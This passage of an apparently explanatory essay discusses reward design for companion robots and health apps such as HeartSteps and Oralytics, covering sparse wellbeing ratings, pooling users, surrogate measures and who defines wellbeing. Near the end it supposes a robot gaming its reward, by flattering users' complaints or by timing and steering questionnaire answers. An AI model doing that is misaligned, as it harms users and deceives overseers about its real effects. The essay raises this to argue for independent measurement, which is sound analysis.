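$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} = 392$$

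That is 392 independent ratings of each strategy, or 784 in total, which would take about 15 years to collect at one a week. Daily mood ratings would shorten this to a little over two years, but they would measure only mood.

A learning program can use whichever strategy is ahead without waiting for statistical significance. After a year, with 26 ratings of each strategy, the better one would be ahead about 76 per cent of the time. This is better than guessing, but the robot would still be using the worse strategy with about one user in four.

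The figure of 15 years also depends on how much the ratings vary. One person's ratings usually vary less from week to week than ratings from different people do. If the variation were half as large, the same improvement would count as 0.4 standard deviations, and 98 ratings of each strategy would be enough, though collecting them would still take nearly four years.

Delayed effects make the problem worse. Weekly switching works only if a strategy's effect appears within the week and then fades, but a friendship revived by a phone call may take months to make someone less lonely. If the robot had to use one strategy for four weeks before each rating, the 15 years would become 60.

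The robot also has to work out which of its conversations caused a change in wellbeing. ElliQ's maker advertises 55 interactions a day, so a weekly rating would reflect 385 interactions, as well as the weather, the user's sleep and any visits from grandchildren. With a discount factor of 0.99 per interaction, the first conversation of the week would get only about 2 per cent as much credit as the last, even if it had mattered more. Keeping to one strategy all week avoids this problem, but then the robot can't learn when a joke would have been better than a question.

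### Pooling users

A hundred users would supply 784 weekly ratings in eight weeks. Some people always give higher ratings than others, but this matters little if everyone experiences both strategies, because the program can compare each person's ratings under one strategy with their ratings under the other.

The drawback of pooling users' data is a worse fit to the individual. Suppose, with invented figures, that suggesting phone calls raises wellbeing by 0.5 standard deviations for 70 per cent of users and lowers it by 0.5 for the rest, perhaps because they have difficult families. The average effect is +0.2, so a program that pools the data will suggest calls to everyone and make 30 per cent of users worse off.

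A compromise is to start from the group's average and give more weight to a person's own ratings as they accumulate:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{own result} + (1-w) \times \text{group average}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Here τ² is the variance of the true effect between people, 0.21 in this example, and s² is the error variance of the person's own result. Suppose one user's ratings are 0.4 standard deviations lower in weeks with suggestions. After four ratings of each strategy, s² is 0.5 and w is 0.30, so the estimate is about +0.02 and the robot continues to suggest calls. If the gap is still 0.4 after 26 ratings of each, w is 0.73 and the estimate is −0.24, so the robot stops. Users who differ from the average in this way may therefore get the wrong strategy for months.

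### HeartSteps and the cost of another suggestion

Health apps have faced the same problem, and researchers have tested learning programs in them with far more data per person than most robot studies collect. HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short walks at up to five moments a day. It aims to make people more active in the long run, but *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a version whose reward was the logarithm of the number of steps taken in the 30 minutes after each of these moments. A wristband counts the steps, so the reward arrives quickly and users need not answer questions.

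This reward alone would encourage too many suggestions, because each one tends to help now and to annoy people later. In the first HeartSteps trial, with 37 people over six weeks, the effect of suggestions on steps shrank as the study went on. Liao and colleagues therefore gave the program a running measure of recent suggestions, called the dosage:

$$X_{t+1} = 0.95\,X_t + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the app sent a suggestion} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

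If the program sent a suggestion at every opportunity, the dosage would climb towards 20. When the suggestions stop, the dosage halves in just under three days. Each night the program estimates how many future steps the person would lose if it sent another suggestion at each dosage. The probability that it sends a suggestion then depends on how likely the immediate benefit is to exceed that loss. The program assumes that a suggestion affects the future only through the dosage, because planning for every long-term consequence would have made the estimates noisier and the learning slower.

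A companion robot could keep a similar record of how often it has recently approached someone. It would also need to limit its experiments, because *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) warns that too many HeartSteps suggestions can make people lose interest in the app altogether.

In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) checked whether the program had really learned what suited each user. They used data from a later trial with 91 people, 63 of whom had enough data to analyse. For 18 of these, the program's predictions of whether suggestions would help appeared consistent. The researchers then reran the program 500 times on simulated versions of the same people for whom suggestions made no difference. In about a fifth of the reruns, chance alone produced a more extreme count than 18. But for 17 of the 18, the program consistently predicted that suggestions would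 help, and none of the 500 reruns produced that many such users. So the program probably learned that suggestions helped many users.

The same check would work for robots. Researchers could run Sota's algorithm on simulated visitors who like all six speaking styles equally and count how often chance alone produces choices as uneven as those in the shopping centre.

### Oralytics and the reward for brushing

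Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease. An hour before each of a person's two usual brushing times, a bandit algorithm decides whether to send a prompt. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, measure the quality of a brushing session in seconds:

$$Q = \min(B - P,\ 180)$$

B is how long the person brushes, and P is how long they press too hard. The cap of 180 prevents the app from rewarding excessive brushing.

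The designers assumed that a prompt never makes the next session worse. A bandit rewarded for Q alone would therefore have no reason to hold back, even if constant prompts made people ignore the app. The reward subtracts a cost for this burden:

$$R = Q - C, \qquad C = \begin{cases} \xi_1\,[\bar{B} > 111 \text{ and } \bar{A} > 0.5] + \xi_2\,[\bar{A} > 0.8] & \text{if the app sends a prompt} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

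B̄ is the person's average brushing quality over the past week, and Ā is the share of brushing times with a prompt, both weighted towards recent days. Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A penalty applies to good brushers once they have had prompts about half the time, because the designers expected them to lose patience sooner. Another applies to anyone prompted more than 80 per cent of the time. The designers planned to set the sizes of the two penalties, ξ₁ and ξ₂, by testing values on simulated users.

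Suppose that ξ₁ is 20 and that a prompt would add 8 seconds to the next session (both figures are invented). For someone who averages 130 seconds and has had prompts 60 per cent of the time, the net reward for a prompt would be 8 − 20 = −12, so the app should not send one. If that person averaged 60 seconds instead, nothing would be subtracted and the reward would be +8, so the app should send the prompt. The penalty is only a way to make a short-sighted program take later harm into account, and the designers still judge the app by Q.

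The first trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that 79 people took part for 70 days each, although an engineering fault spoiled the data of seven. The program pooled everyone's data because each person supplied data from only 140 decisions. In simulations based on the trial, pooling had a consistent but very small advantage, with an average brushing quality of 69.7 seconds compared with 69.4 when the program learned separately for each person.

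The program learned that evening prompts helped people who had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It also learned that morning prompts did not help people who were already brushing almost ideally, had received more prompts and had opened the app. Reruns like those for HeartSteps showed that a third pattern, which looked just as convincing on a graph, was probably due to chance. These findings concern when to send a prompt and do not show that the app improves brushing overall. A randomised trial with 230 people, listed in Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, is due to finish in September 2027. All participants use the electronic toothbrush and app, but only one group gets the coaching.

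A companion robot could use the same reward structure, with a cap on the short-term benefit and a penalty for approaching someone too often. Finding a replacement for Q would be harder. Dentists recommend two minutes of brushing twice a day, but nobody knows what amount or kind of conversation protects people from loneliness.

### One rating for twelve decisions

The HeartSteps team has since changed its reward. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* that recent evidence suggests whether people stay active depends more on how they feel about activity than on short bouts of it. A program can raise step counts over the next half hour by nagging, but this might make walking feel like a chore.

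A trial called ADAPT, planned to start in autumn 2026, will therefore reward the program based on participants' scores on a weekly questionnaire about how being active feels. About 75 people in cardiac rehabilitation will use the program for 36 weeks. It decides twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, whether to suggest activity, so each weekly score covers 12 decisions. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of learning from these weekly scores, using simulations based on data from 28 people in an earlier trial.

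Standard learning did no better than sending suggestions at random. The only version that did better divided the weekly score among the 12 decisions based on what happened after each one, such as the number of steps in the next four hours and how pleasant the person expected activity to be that day. The improvement was small unless the simulated suggestions had strong effects. This is discouraging for companion robots, which would have to divide each weekly rating among hundreds of conversations.

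Some of the program's other methods would be useful in a robot. If someone doesn't complete the full questionnaire, the program estimates their score from a shorter version or from their steps and daily reports. It also treats a skipped survey as a sign that the person may be finding the app less useful. A robot would still learn little from people with consistently high scores, because their ratings have little room to rise. Liu and colleagues left seven such people out of the simulation.

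Asking more often would help, but it can annoy people. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, designed a program that chooses when to ask as well as how to act, and takes into account the harm that asking may do later. The program can eventually stop asking if it uses the answers only to learn how well its actions work, but it may have to continue if its actions depend on how the person is that day. A robot that chats differently with lonely and contented people may also have to keep asking, because people's moods change.

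### Testing a short-term stand-in

Designers need more than a correlation with wellbeing to justify rewarding a stand-in that can be measured sooner. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared these drugs with a placebo, more of the patients who took the drugs died, even though the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats.

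A better test randomly assigns people to different strategies and measures both the stand-in, S, and the long-term outcome, Y. If the stand-in captures everything that the strategy, A, does to the outcome, then

$$P(Y \mid S, A) = P(Y \mid S)$$

In other words, among people with the same value of S, the outcome should not depend on the strategy they received. Suppose that people with the same mood are less lonely six months later if their robot suggested phone calls. Mood would then reflect only part of the benefit of the calls.

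*Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2025) applies a related method to the first HeartSteps trial. It examines whether suggestions in the first five weeks raised immediate activity, and whether that increase raised average daily steps in the sixth week. Even steps in the sixth week are only a proxy for lasting habits, and a trial of 37 people can detect only fairly large effects.

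Goodhart's law still applies to a stand-in that passes such a test, because the test covers only the strategies in the trial. For example, a company might test mood after conversations as a stand-in for loneliness six months later.

| Strategy | Mood after conversations (out of 10) | Change in loneliness score |
|---|---|---|
| Read the news | 6.0 | 0 |
| Ask about the user's family | 6.5 | −1 |
| Suggest a phone call | 7.0 | −2 |
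| Agree with complaints about relatives (not in the trial) | 7.8 | +3 |

Among the three strategies in the trial, better mood always went with less loneliness. A robot that writes its own sentences could later find a fourth strategy that earns the highest reward but makes users lonelier.

The company would have to keep measuring loneliness after the robot starts learning. It could leave a random group of users on the old policy and, after six months, compare their loneliness with that of users on the new one. By the formula above, it would need 392 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The results would come far too slowly to guide individual conversations, but the company could use them to decide whether to keep its stand-in.

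Anderson and colleagues propose several signals for training language models that a robot could use too. The easiest to produce is a score for each reply, based on features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone consider another person's point of view. A harder one is a prediction of how a conversation will turn out, which a model is trained to make from the first part. The hardest is a comparison of whole conversations by what happened afterwards, such as whether people regretted a decision. The easier signals still need testing against later outcomes, which take time to measure.

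### Who decides what wellbeing is?

Anderson and colleagues argue that companies should offer at least one widely available mode of their language models that is designed for users' long-term wellbeing instead of their immediate approval. An assistant that always defers to its users may repeatedly reassure someone who would do better to face a problem, but people may resist or stop using one that pushes too hard. They propose letting users choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them like a coach. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it.

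A serious objection is that whoever defines wellbeing gains power over the user. If a company counted frequent contact with relatives as wellbeing, it would record an improvement whenever its robot persuaded a woman who enjoys solitude to phone relatives she would rather avoid. She could not easily object, because the robot would supposedly be acting for her own good.

One reply is that an engagement reward already gives a company this power. The company chooses to increase time with the robot, and users seldom know this. Anderson and colleagues would have companies disclose what each mode optimises, so that users and auditors could check its behaviour. Disclosure would make the company's power easier to challenge, but the company would still have it.

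The choice of questionnaire can give users back some of the power to define wellbeing. The Satisfaction with Life Scale lets people judge their lives by their own standards. The PERMA Profiler, which Anderson and colleagues also recommend, covers components that its developers selected, including positive emotion, relationships and meaning. Functioning scales treat having less difficulty with household tasks as better. Few people would dispute that, but it matters more to some than to others.

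Users could also set the goal themselves. In the week-long study by Shah and colleagues, 30 of the 38 students changed or rejected some of the text-based coach's suggestions. One corrected a goal of 30 minutes of intense exercise a week to 180. A robot rewarded for obedience would be penalised for such corrections, although they show people deciding what they want. Shah and colleagues also warn that a physical robot may put more pressure on people to comply, so agreeing to a goal the robot proposed is weaker evidence of what a person wants.

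Letting users choose helps less when someone else makes the choice. If a daughter buys the robot for her mother and selects the coaching mode, her mother has not opted in. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults, labels and interface design can steer people even when they choose for themselves, and say auditors should examine these too.

Measuring wellbeing also requires collecting intimate information about people, perhaps for years. Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-up questions should be voluntary, collect as little information as possible and protect privacy. They add that the alternative is to keep optimising for engagement without checking its long-term effects.

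A robot that asks the questions might also learn to get better answers without improving the person's life. It could ask just after a joke, or gradually persuade a lonely man not to expect visitors, so that he might report being more satisfied with his life. Someone else should therefore ask the questions, at times the robot cannot choose. Some questions should also be about things that do not depend on the person's expectations, such as how many people visited that month.
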